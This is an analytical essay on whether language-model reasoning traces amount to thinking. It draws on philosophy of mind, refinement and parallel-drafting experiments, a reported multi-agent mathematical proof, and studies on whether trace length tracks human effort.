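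In one respect, a reasoning trace is more like talking to oneself aloud than like inner speech, because it consists of actual text. Philosophers disagree about whether inner speech is speech or only a mental image of it. Gilbert Ryle, for example, took it to be speech. That question doesn't arise for talking aloud or for a trace.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares traces to thinking out loud, in which "intermediate steps that are spoken feed back into reasoning". Chalmers also asks whether a trace could serve as a *thought log*, a running record of everything a system believes, wants or supposes. Traces are less suited to this role because they are often inaccurate and probably leave out a great deal. Chalmers adds that there is even less reason to expect a chain of thought to match what goes on inside a system that doesn't use it to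 reason.

Buckner suggests that it might be better to treat a language model as the inner speech of a larger system. A person's inner speech works together with perception, memory, imagination and long-term goals, and a language model alone lacks most of these. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, for instance, separate components described the scene and checked whether each action had worked. Their findings were added in plain English to the text from which a language model planned the next action. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why it had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

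This changes the claim about reasoning tokens, because the thinker would be the whole system and the tokens would be one of its means of thinking. Buckner also leaves open whether the system's other parts would understand the text well enough for it to count as steps in reasoning. Many current models search the web, run programs and read the results mid-trace, so they are already between a bare language model and the larger system Buckner describes. A model that solves a mathematics problem without tools is still close to a bare language model.

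An early test for inner speech shows how much reasoning models have changed the question. In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory (2024) questioned a 2022 OpenAI model that wrote no reasoning trace. They asked it to give only the last word of an answer, which a person would do by saying the rest silently. When asked who was first on the moon, it answered "Armstrong". When asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it answered "Bells" instead of "sleigh". It correctly answered that "dog" rhymes with "log", but said that "shorten" does not rhyme with the invented word "lorten", even though its explanation gave both words the same vowel sound, "o".

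Mann and Gregory found the evidence mixed at best and concluded that conversation is a poor test of mental states. They argue that an advanced autocomplete system can talk like a person, so we should be very reluctant to attribute mental states to a system we know is advanced autocomplete. Millière and Buckner would call this inference a *redescription fallacy*. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't show that it only predicts tokens, because solving a problem may be the best way to predict what comes next.

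Mann and Gregory define inner speech as internal representations that have the structure of language and that an agent generates and can access. A hidden reasoning trace nearly meets this definition by design, because the model generates it in English and can read it in later passes. If "internal" means hidden from the user, as Comșa and Shanahan use the word, the main remaining doubt is whether the model is an agent. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read the hidden words directly instead of inferring them from a conversation. So a reasoning model may well have inner speech in this sense, but whether it thinks with that speech is a harder question.

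### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that thinking can extend beyond the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

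They proposed four conditions for a case like Otto's, though they were unsure whether the last is necessary. A reasoning trace meets some of them better than the notebook does:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| It is always there and regularly used | Otto carries it everywhere | every later pass has it as input, though the model may ignore parts of it |
| Its contents are easy to get at | Otto has to find the page | the network can access all of it at once |
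| The user trusts it automatically | Otto doesn't question the entries | models often follow altered steps, but sometimes notice and correct them |
| The user consciously accepted the contents earlier | Otto did so when writing them down | the model wrote the contents, but nobody knows whether it accepted them consciously |

The notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example stores lasting beliefs, whereas software often deletes a reasoning trace after the model answers. A trace is therefore a poor candidate for a set of beliefs, but it could still be part of a thinking process. Clark and Chalmers also discuss a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles to find a word. They count the rearranging as part of the player's thinking, even though the arrangement lasts only a few seconds.

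Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. A pencil affects how someone does a sum, but the pencil isn't thinking. By the same reasoning, experiments in which changing 147 changes the answer show that the token affects the thinking process, not that it is part of that process.

This is a fair objection to the claim that the tokens themselves are thinking, but that claim isn't part of the three-premise argument. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a model thinks, if it thinks at all, in many short passes connected by notes, and it doesn't think with its tokens in the way that Inga thinks with her memory. People who do long division on paper are in the same position if the paper isn't part of their minds, and we still say they worked out the answer by thinking.

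The larger problem with applying the example to a model is that Otto's notebook extends a mind nobody doubts he has, while critics doubt that a language model has a mind to extend. The example can't establish that a system that relies on written notes is thinking, even if it shows that relying on them doesn't rule out thinking.

### Which accounts make the claim true

| Account | Is generating a trace reasoning? | What would settle it |
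|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's taking condition | no, unless the model has conscious beliefs and draws its conclusions because of them | no known experiment |
| Bare inferential transitions | possibly, for some steps | evidence that the network applies logical rules to the structure of what it represents |
| Shea's non-content-specific computation | yes, when the model follows a general procedure | tests with unfamiliar contents, and experiments on the network |
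| Buckner's lower bound | probably, on many problems | evidence that the model does more than retrieve memorized answers |
| Kempt and Lavie's behavioral account | yes | success at solving problems by imitating how people think them through |

Premise 3 is closest to Shea's account but less demanding, because it doesn't require the procedure to be general. A chain of associations could therefore satisfy it by going from a question to an answer through meaningful steps, each triggered by the last, though most philosophers would not call that reasoning. Requiring a general procedure would exclude such chains, but the Catalan program would still meet the requirement.

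A defender can exclude the program by also requiring flexibility. The program can do only one thing, whereas large reasoning models working on difficult problems choose between methods, apply them to new subjects and sometimes abandon one that isn't working. In the thought-anchor experiments, sentences in which a model made a plan or changed course were often the ones that most affected its answer. The evidence for general procedures inside large models is more limited and comes mainly from their success on new problems, because the clearest experiments on networks used small transformers trained for a single task.

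With both requirements added, premise 3 is a reasonable account of one kind of thinking, and it doesn't require consciousness. People who believe all thinking is conscious will reject it. They would also have to say that the people who saw p for a twentieth of a second weren't thinking when they arrived at q. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would deny this, but Boghossian could accept it.

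## Drafts refined in sequence and in parallel

Some systems use several model calls to answer one question, and each call receives only the text that the software passes to it. The three-premise argument covers these systems only if a later call uses the output of an earlier one, as a step in long division uses an earlier remainder.

### How drafts pass from one round to the next

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, compare two ways of passing drafts on. In *sequential refinement*, the model answers a problem $x$, and the software then sends it the problem again together with its own answer. The prompt tells the model to treat the answer as unverified and to improve it "without starting from scratch". If $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $s_t$ is the current draft, each round is:

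$$s_{t+1} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(x, s_t)$$

Only the latest draft goes into the next call, so the input stays short however many rounds there are.

*Parallel-Distill-Refine* works on several drafts at once. In round $r$, the model writes $m_r$ drafts independently of each other. Each of these calls receives the problem and a *workspace* $C^{(r-1)}$, a short text based on the previous round's drafts, which is empty at the start. A distillation step $\mathcal{D}$ then turns the new drafts into the next workspace, which may contain at most $\kappa$ tokens:

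$$S^{(r)} = \left\{ s_i^{(r)} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(x, C^{(r-1)}) \right\}_{i=1}^{m_r}$$

$$C^{(r)} \leftarrow \mathcal{D}(x, S^{(r)}), \qquad |C^{(r)}| \le \kappa$$

Each workspace replaces the one before, so nothing accumulates. The last round produces a single draft, which is the answer.

Distillation can take several forms. The model can write one summary of all the drafts, listing where they agree, where they contradict each other, and what remains open. It can also grade the drafts and pass on the best few unchanged, or the software can pick a few at random.

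Madaan and colleagues count tokens in two ways. Here $\text{in}_c$ and $\text{out}_c$ are the tokens that call $c$ reads and writes, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the *accepted path*, the chain of calls that leads to the final answer:

$$B_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{P}} (\text{in}_c + \text{out}_c) \qquad\qquad B_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{all } c} (\text{in}_c + \text{out}_c)$$

The first budget approximates how long the user waits, because drafts in the same round can run at the same time. The second approximates the cost.

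One of their settings uses 16, 8 and 4 drafts and passes on two each time. A run goes like this:

1. Sixteen calls receive only the problem. Each writes a trace and a solution. The software deletes the traces and keeps two of the solutions.
2. Eight calls receive the problem and two first-round solutions, and write new ones. The software again keeps two.
3. Four calls do the same with two second-round solutions.
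4. One last call receives two third-round solutions and writes the answer.

That makes 29 calls. If each generated 10,000 tokens, the accepted path would contain 40,000 tokens and the whole run 290,000, not counting the prompts and the selection.

### What refinement gained in 2025

The table shows the average accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini over 16 runs on two years of the AIME. The accepted-path budget was 49,000 tokens, with up to about 16,000 tokens of thinking per call.

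| Procedure | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long trace | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Sequential refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 86.7% | 82.9% |

The comparison was probably less even than Madaan and colleagues suggest when they present the budgets as equal. They capped o3-mini's output at 26,624 tokens per call, so a single trace could not have used all 49,000. The parallel procedure also used far more tokens in total.

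In a second comparison, both methods used 442,000 tokens in total with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sequential refinement reached 90.4% on AIME 2024 after 17 rounds, while the parallel procedure reached 90.6% with only 172,000 of its tokens on the accepted path. For this model, drafting in parallel saved time but not tokens. Across all the settings tested, sequential refinement made the best use of Gemini's total tokens, while for o3-mini the parallel procedure did best on both total tokens and tokens on the accepted path.

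The form of the workspace mattered most for o3-mini. On AIME 2025, with up to 16,384 thinking tokens per call, it scored 84.8% when given a summary of all the drafts and 71.9% when given two random drafts. Gemini scored 84.4% and 80.6%. Having o3-mini identify the flaws in its draft before revising it also raised its sequential refinement score on AIME 2025 from 73.1% to 77.9% at the largest thinking budget, but made little difference for Gemini.

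Results on four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini usually got wrong suggest that refinement mostly builds on something an early draft already got right, though the numbers are small. On two of the problems, 3 of 32 first-round drafts were correct. Widening the search from 16 first-round drafts to 32 and adding a round raised the final success rate from 7 in 16 to 10 in 16 on one of these problems, but left it at 3 in 16 on the other. On the remaining two problems, no first-round draft was correct, and the wider search never succeeded.

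Models normally learn to write one long trace, so Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the procedure. In half the training examples, the model wrote four drafts, received two of them back and earned a reward if its refined solution was correct. The other half used an ordinary outcome reward. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training | One long trace | Parallel-Distill-Refine |
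|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Both kinds from the start | 69.6% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary first, then both kinds | 70.0% | 80.8% |

The model in the last row received more training overall, which could explain some of its five-point gain. On AIME 2025, training with both kinds from the start raised the procedure's accuracy by only 1.7 points and lowered single-trace accuracy by 2.1. But after ordinary training alone, the procedure already beat a single trace by 6 to 8 points, so models can evidently use their own drafts without much training in doing so.

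### When only wrong drafts are passed on

According to Premise 2, tokens affect the answer through their content. Madaan and colleagues tested something close to this by controlling which drafts went into the workspace. The software either picked two at random, passed on only correct drafts when there were any, or passed on only incorrect ones. Correct drafts raised accuracy above the random condition, while incorrect drafts lowered it sharply, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini.

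The content of the drafts evidently mattered. The same model had written the incorrect drafts in the same style and about the right problem. If drafts helped only as cues for similar problems, or as extra positions for hidden computation, as rows of dots can, the incorrect drafts should have worked almost as well as the correct ones.

It is less clear which part of the content mattered. Each draft ends with an answer, and the model may have copied it. Copying would still be an effect of content, but it wouldn't show that the model followed the steps. A better test would keep a draft's steps and remove its final answer, or keep the answer and replace the steps with steps from another problem.

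The new call receives neither the deleted trace nor its stored activations, so anything it gets from the earlier round has to come through the workspace. Researchers can therefore change everything the model receives from its earlier work. This is harder within a single trace, where the same information may appear more than once.

Wrong text doesn't always do harm. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns of conversation, and replaced some of the models' earlier replies with wrong ones. Models that answered without thinking, including larger ones, then made more new mistakes. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier replies were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models' traces didn't refer back to the earlier replies. In the refinement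 experiments, by contrast, the prompt told the model to build on the drafts. Wrong text seems to do most harm when the model uses it, as premise 2 would predict.

### Answers that become working material

Between rounds, the software deletes the text that companies call thinking and keeps the text they call the answer. If thinking were whatever a model writes between its thinking markers, no thinking would pass from one round to the next, and later rounds could build only on finished answers.

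A definition by function handles this better. The model writes a draft to present a solution to a reader, then uses the same draft as material for a further step in the next round. Similarly, a mathematician's preprint reports a result to its readers and may also be what its author starts from the following week. So whether a passage is an answer or a step can depend on how it is used after the model writes it.

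Deleting the traces, however, can remove the record of failed approaches. A solution usually leaves them out, so a later call may try them again. Within one long trace, a failed attempt stays in the input and can steer the model away from repeating it. A summary could record failed approaches too, but in the experiments it was based on the solutions alone.

The small workspace needn't prevent long reasoning. Madaan and colleagues compare the procedure to a computer with very little memory, which can still determine whether two points in a huge network are connected by moving from point to point at random and storing little more than its current position. The comparison shows only what the procedure could do in principle, but it fits the way people work through a long problem with one sheet of notes that they keep rewriting.

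### Which drafts belong to the thinking

An *information-flow test* can identify which drafts could have contributed to an answer. In a diagram of the calls, an arrow runs from one call to another if the second has text from the first in its input. A draft can be part of the thinking behind the final answer only if a path of arrows leads from it to that answer. A draft that passes the test may still not have contributed, because a call may ignore text in its input.

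In the run with 16, 8 and 4 drafts, the result depends on how the software fills the workspace:

| Procedure | What the final answer can draw on |
|---|---|
| The same two drafts go to every call in the next round | 6 of the 28 earlier drafts |
| Each call gets its own random pair | 6 to 14 of the 28 |
| Each round's drafts go into one summary | all 28, in shortened form |
| A majority vote among 29 independent attempts | 29 final answers and none of the steps |

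A discarded draft may have involved thinking, with the model working through the problem step by step to an answer. But if the software drops the draft at random, it contributes nothing to the final answer. If the model grades the drafts first, a rejected draft slightly affects which draft survives, because its low grade lets another through, but its steps go no further.

The attempts in a *majority vote* are generated independently, and *BatchParScale* (2026) notes that this is still true when a verifier picks the winner. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) criticizes voting in general for discarding correct intermediate work. Suppose an attempt at finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 correctly computes the remainder 147 and then makes a mistake. The vote counts only its wrong final answer.

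Researchers nevertheless call such sampling "parallel thinking", as *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) does. The name is reasonable only if it means many separate pieces of thinking about the same question, not one larger piece, because a vote among a hundred attempts contains no line of reasoning longer than the longest attempt. Counting the votes reduces the hundred answers to one by a fixed rule that has nothing to do with the problem.

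A *summary that merges drafts* passes the test easily. The model that writes it has every draft in its input, so it can take a lemma from one and a correction from another, and the next round can start from a combination that no single draft contained. Merging also provides some evidence for premise 2. If a summary helps even though it rewords the drafts, the useful content probably doesn't depend on their exact wording. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same model writes the drafts and the summary and could preserve cues that people wouldn't notice.

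The summary can also lose correct work. On the Gemini problem where three early drafts were correct but the success rate stayed low, Madaan and colleagues suspect that the later rounds failed to verify or use the correct work. When only one of many drafts is good, a summary of what most of them agree on will be wrong.

Commercial systems also divide problems into parts. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Muse Spark has a "contemplating" mode in which subagents reason about different parts of a task in parallel. No subagent could solve the task alone, so a later call has to read their results. The information-flow test would count every result that this call receives.

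### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest published example is the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a smoothly moving fluid, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased model worked in groups and could message others in their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

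These agents went well beyond voting and followed the same cycle of drafting, distilling and refining on a much larger scale. The agents sent each other results, and people at OpenAI passed results between groups. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents it moved to Navier–Stokes. Later it used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such prompts.

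Most of the text probably never left the agent that wrote it. The agents generated about 48,000 tokens per message. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the messages, but few can have been that long if the agents were to read many of them. The longest chain of dependent steps was also a tiny part of the whole. At 100 tokens a second, a chain that never paused would reach about 32 million tokens in 88 hours, or about 0.02% of the 130 billion, even if it passed from agent to agent.

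If the work was thinking, it doesn't clearly belong to the model, even though every agent ran on it. Copies of the same model also answer thousands of unrelated questions at the same time, and nobody would call those one train of thought. OpenAI also replaced the model with a further trained version during the run, and the agents continued from the existing text. Levy and colleagues' whiteboard analogy helps explain this. If someone else walked into the room halfway through, read the board and carried on, the work on the board would still be one piece of reasoning, although no single person had done it.

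Another candidate is the individual agent. An agent that worked out a lemma step by step meets the argument's conditions as well as any single trace does. But no agent could have written more than a small part of the 130 billion tokens, and the final proof may depend on lemmas from many agents.

The group is the best candidate for what worked out the whole proof, but it needn't have a mind to have done so. People say that a research team found a proof without supposing that the team is a thinker in addition to its members. Premise 3 requires only meaningful steps that respond to each other, and those steps can be spread over many agents. Someone who thinks that all thinking needs a single subject will have to say that the group's work consisted of thousands of pieces of thinking, connected by messages.

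OpenAI's staff also planned part of the search. They chose the problems, assigned different versions of the question to different groups and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After the related problem was solved, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising and moved agents to it. Part of the thinking that led to the proof was therefore human, although the mathematical steps came from the agents.

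The dispute over credit shows a limit of the test. Axios writes that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related equations, before the two released it. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Such an influence would have come through training, so a map of who read which draft would not reveal it.

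### One long chain or many short ones

Voting among attempts doesn't lengthen any of them, so it should fail on problems that need more steps than each attempt contains. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a problem about networks. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points. Only one of two target points is connected to a given starting point, and the model has to say which.

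The first theorem compares one chain of polynomial length with polynomially many short chains whose length stays constant as the network grows. The long chain solves the problem, while a majority vote among the short ones ends up no better than a coin toss on large networks. A transformer that writes only a constant number of tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. Counting votes is also in TC⁰, so voting doesn't let the short chains solve problems outside it. The theorem rests on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable with very little memory lie outside TC⁰.

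The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from another theorem, about networks with a series of junctions. Each junction is connected to the next by a short route of length $l$ and a long one of length $2l$. The chain can't see ahead, so it has to guess which route is shorter. With $d$ sections, the shortest path has length $ld$. A chain with room for slightly more than $2ld$ steps almost always reaches the target. A chain with room for clearly fewer than $\tfrac{3}{2}ld$ steps does little better than chance, because it needs an unusually large number of correct guesses.

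Suppose there are ten junctions and a chain has room only for the shortest path. If it picks one of two onward routes at random each time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Doubling its length would let it arrive even with ten bad guesses, as long as it never turned back. In a vote, chains that had to guess the target outnumber the rare chain that arrives. In general, the number of short chains needed grows exponentially with $d$.

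This theorem is about an abstract searcher that can only look up the neighbors of points it has already found. Mirtaheri and colleagues have experimental support for treating transformers this way, but no proof. They trained four-layer transformers on such networks. With five sections, a model that had learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, always found a valid path, while a model trained to write only the shortest path never did. With three sections, the shortest-path model's success rate over repeated attempts closely matched the odds of guessing right at every junction.

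Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models behaved similarly on a small network of this kind. They needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than chance, and more attempts helped only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that once the chains are long enough, extra attempts can be a better use of tokens than longer chains.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar failure in their running-total task. In each turn, the model looked up the numbers assigned to certain words and added them to the total. Gemma 3 12B either wrote out its steps or answered immediately many times and took a vote, using about the same number of tokens either way. With two words per turn, voting did only slightly better than a single immediate answer and much worse than writing out the steps. Yet a transformer can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so this task doesn't strictly need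 a long chain. A model may depend on written steps even where the theorems don't require them, because it never learned the parallel method.

On other tasks, independent attempts do better than revision. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on current low-cost models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* In the parallel condition, a model wrote three answers and then picked one, while in the sequential condition it criticized its answer and revised it if necessary. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B were tested both ways. On 60 competition mathematics problems, choosing among three answers raised Flash from 46 correct to 52, and revision raised it to 48. Qwen3-Next fell from 31 to 30 with either method. But revision was much cheaper, so the results don't show how the two methods compare at equal cost.

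Yang and colleagues give a formula for when revision helps. If $p$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong ones that revision fixes, and $d$ the share of correct ones that it spoils, accuracy changes by:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy and revision fixes 10% of its mistakes but spoils 5% of its correct answers, its accuracy falls by two percentage points. At the same rates, a more accurate model would lose more, because it has more correct answers to spoil and fewer mistakes to fix. When Flash reviewed its own progress every two steps while completing tasks in simulated apps, its successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. It couldn't go back to an untouched first attempt, because its actions had already changed the apps.

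A model can write a correct draft and fail to choose it. Qwen3-Next wrote at least one correct answer to 38 of the mathematics problems but submitted a correct one for only 30. On programming problems, the models often failed to name a choice. When the five models judged their own candidates, they submitted 376 correct programs out of 500. Picking the program that passed the most public examples would have given 453. Much of the value of parallel drafts therefore depends on how one is selected, which for the programming problems didn't require a model.

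### Revisions that repeat the same answer

Another weakness of sequential revision is that it often settles on an answer and stays there, as Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. They call a set of answers an *attractor* if a procedure rarely leaves it after entering it. They tested three models, using three procedures, on two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems and one set of games. The first procedure summarized the latest answer and wrote a new one from the summary. The second criticized the latest answer and revised it. The third kept 12 answers at a time and wrote each new one after reading a random selection of the old ones.

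On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. The rate ranged from 23% to 89% and was usually highest for the procedure with 12 answers. That procedure closely resembles Parallel-Distill-Refine with random selection, so starting from many drafts doesn't keep a run out of an attractor if the model copies earlier drafts when writing later ones.

A good procedure should settle once it has the right answer, but it can also settle on a wrong one. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question. Among the pairs in which both runs settled, about 15% had exactly one run that settled only on wrong answers. The researchers estimate that helping runs escape these wrong answers could raise accuracy by about six percentage points.

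Repeated answers also show why the information-flow test is only a minimum requirement. A draft that copies the previous one depends on it completely, so an experiment that altered the earlier answer would find a strong effect. But copying doesn't get any closer to an answer. A new round adds to the thinking only if the model does something with the draft, such as checking a step or combining two partial results. A check that finds no mistake can count, even though the answer stays the same.

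When the software chose at random among gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B for each call, the share of runs that settled within four rounds was 21 percentage points lower than with gpt-oss-120b alone. The share of problems on which a correct answer appeared at some point was also 3.3 percentage points higher for the mixed runs than for the same number of independent attempts by the same mixture. This is evidence that revision can reach solutions that repeated sampling misses, at least for these models, which are not among the strongest.

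The weaker models also led runs away from correct answers they had already found, so simple mixing lowered final accuracy below that of gpt-oss-120b alone. A schedule that balanced mixing with calls to the strongest model raised the accuracy of the 12-answer procedure by 2.2 points on the larger set of mathematics problems. In those runs, three different models took turns on the same drafts, so a solution could start with one model and end with another.

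## Whether more tokens mean more thinking

A draft that only repeats the previous one can use as many tokens as a draft that corrects it. People who recommend longer traces or more rounds because they give a model more time to think must therefore also assume that token count measures how much the model thinks.

Each token takes one forward pass, so a longer trace always involves more computation, but it is less clear whether it involves more thinking. A student who spends an hour on an exam question may have worked through twenty steps or repeated the same few, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

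### Trace length and human response times

R1-Zero popularized the idea that more tokens mean more thinking. During training, its traces grew much longer as its accuracy on the AIME rose. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek presented the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

Comparisons with people provide more direct evidence. In a 2025 study described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave the same problems to volunteers and to reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The seven types of problem ranged from arithmetic to the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The researchers timed the volunteers to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware.

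*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that R1 tended to produce longer traces on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types. The 0.97 compares only seven averages, so the 0.57 is more informative. It means that, within a type, R1's token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times.

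De Varda told MIT News that the models' real computation probably happens in some abstract, non-linguistic form, since their traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. If so, token counts measure effort only indirectly, like counting the sheets of scrap paper someone used.

Longer problems also take longer to read, which could produce a correlation without any thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) removed this effect. The study used 160 very short stories with the middle missing, and 120 people each judged 40 of them. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. People had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone had rung during a performance.

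After Arthur controlled for problem length, the correlations between people's times and the traces of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. R1 reached 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation therefore doesn't clearly depend on the training that made R1 a reasoning model.

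For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 when Arthur used a more random sampling setting and averaged 25 runs per story. The length of any one trace evidently depends partly on chance. The average length reflects how hard the problem is for the model more than what the model did in a particular attempt.

The link between token use and difficulty extends beyond problems that people also find hard. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, reports that token use rose roughly exponentially with task difficulty for essentially every model tested.

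### What the critics of the comparison say

Hu and Wang summarize three criticisms of de Varda's study, all from 2026. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems such as 2 + 2, so they concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of verbosity. Y. Hu argued that the tokens may help the model produce later text without accurately representing its computation. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly through different mechanisms.

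De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim only a robust similarity in how people and models spend effort, not a shared algorithm, which answers Dujmović's objection. Hu's point about faithfulness doesn't weaken the finding much either, because a trace could misdescribe the computation and still get longer on harder problems. The objection from Vankov's group is more serious, because a model that can do just as well with fewer tokens didn't need the extra ones. But if the model could already solve nearly all the problems at the lowest effort setting, more effort could improve its results only slightly.

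Hu and Wang tested both gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's seven tasks. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every level. They conclude that models learn in training how to distribute their tokens across problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average length was practically the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang themselves write that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. Effort settings can make a much larger difference. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how models choose between options, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium as at minimal.

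Their results on arithmetic are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those with two and three numbers, or with and without carrying. The harder sums got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problem used numerals but not when it used words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. A general tendency to write long traces wouldn't produce such specific differences.

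However, a model that writes out its working will write more when a problem takes more steps, as would a simple program that prints every line of a long division. The arithmetic results show that length increases with the number of steps in a procedure, which is a reasonable measure of work, but not that the model needed each of those steps.

Models can also learn to write long traces without learning when to write them. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study of models trained to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The imitating models also wrote long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

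### How the reward can lengthen traces

R1-Zero's growing traces may be partly a side effect of the training formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the formula divides each output's score by its length. If $A_i$ is the score of output $i$ relative to its group and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, the push on each token is proportional to:

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Take the earlier example of 16 outputs, four of them right, in which a right output scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The push per token depends on how long the output is:

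| Output | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0017 | +0.00017 |
| Wrong | −0.0006 | −0.00006 |

Each token in the long wrong output gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, training favors the short ones.

Samineni and colleagues make a related argument in *RL in Name Only?* (2025). The formula spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens, so training doesn't distinguish the tokens that contributed to the reward from those that didn't. They argue that this makes the method very similar to ordinary training on selected examples. They tested a simpler procedure that trains on a model's own outputs, sorted into right and wrong, and it performed about as well as DeepSeek's method. Training on both right and wrong outputs led to longer responses than training on the right ones alone. They conclude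 that people often mistake this lengthening for better reasoning.

Traces that get longer during training are therefore poor evidence that a model is thinking more. But the formula can't explain all of R1-Zero's progress. The model's accuracy rose fivefold, and a bias toward longer wrong answers doesn't make answers right. Dividing by length also predicts *shorter* right answers, so if those got longer too, something else must have lengthened them. On long serial problems, an obvious candidate is writing more steps. The model could have learned to write useful steps, which raised both accuracy and length, while the formula added more text that didn't help.

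### Long traces for open grids

Maze experiments from Kambhampati's group show that a model can write long traces for easy problems. On mazes like those in its training data, a model trained on A* logs wrote longer traces when the A* search was longer. The group then gave such a model grids without walls, where A* needs very little work because it can head almost straight for the goal. The model often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it reached its length limit, and failed to find the path.

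*Performative Thinking?* uses experiments of this kind to argue against trace length as a measure of thinking. The model may have learned only how long the log usually is for a certain kind of maze.

A defender can reply that an open grid is easy for A* but not for a model trained only on mazes with corridors, just as people struggle with simple tasks that look unfamiliar. Trace length can then still be linked to difficulty *for the model*. But if a trace can grow because the task is unfamiliar, a long trace doesn't show that the model has made more progress on the problem.

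### Making a model continue

If tokens measured thinking, forcing a model to write more should usually help. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model was about to end its trace, the software replaced the closing tag with the word "Wait", so the model kept writing. The researchers repeated this many times.

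Accuracy first rose and then fell. The smallest model's results on grade-school math problems were typical:

| Average trace length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 tokens (the model's own choice) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% |

Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line, the model's answers form a bell curve with spread $\sigma_\pi$, and the reward is another bell curve with spread $\sigma_r$. If $d$ is the distance between the two peaks, the expected reward is:

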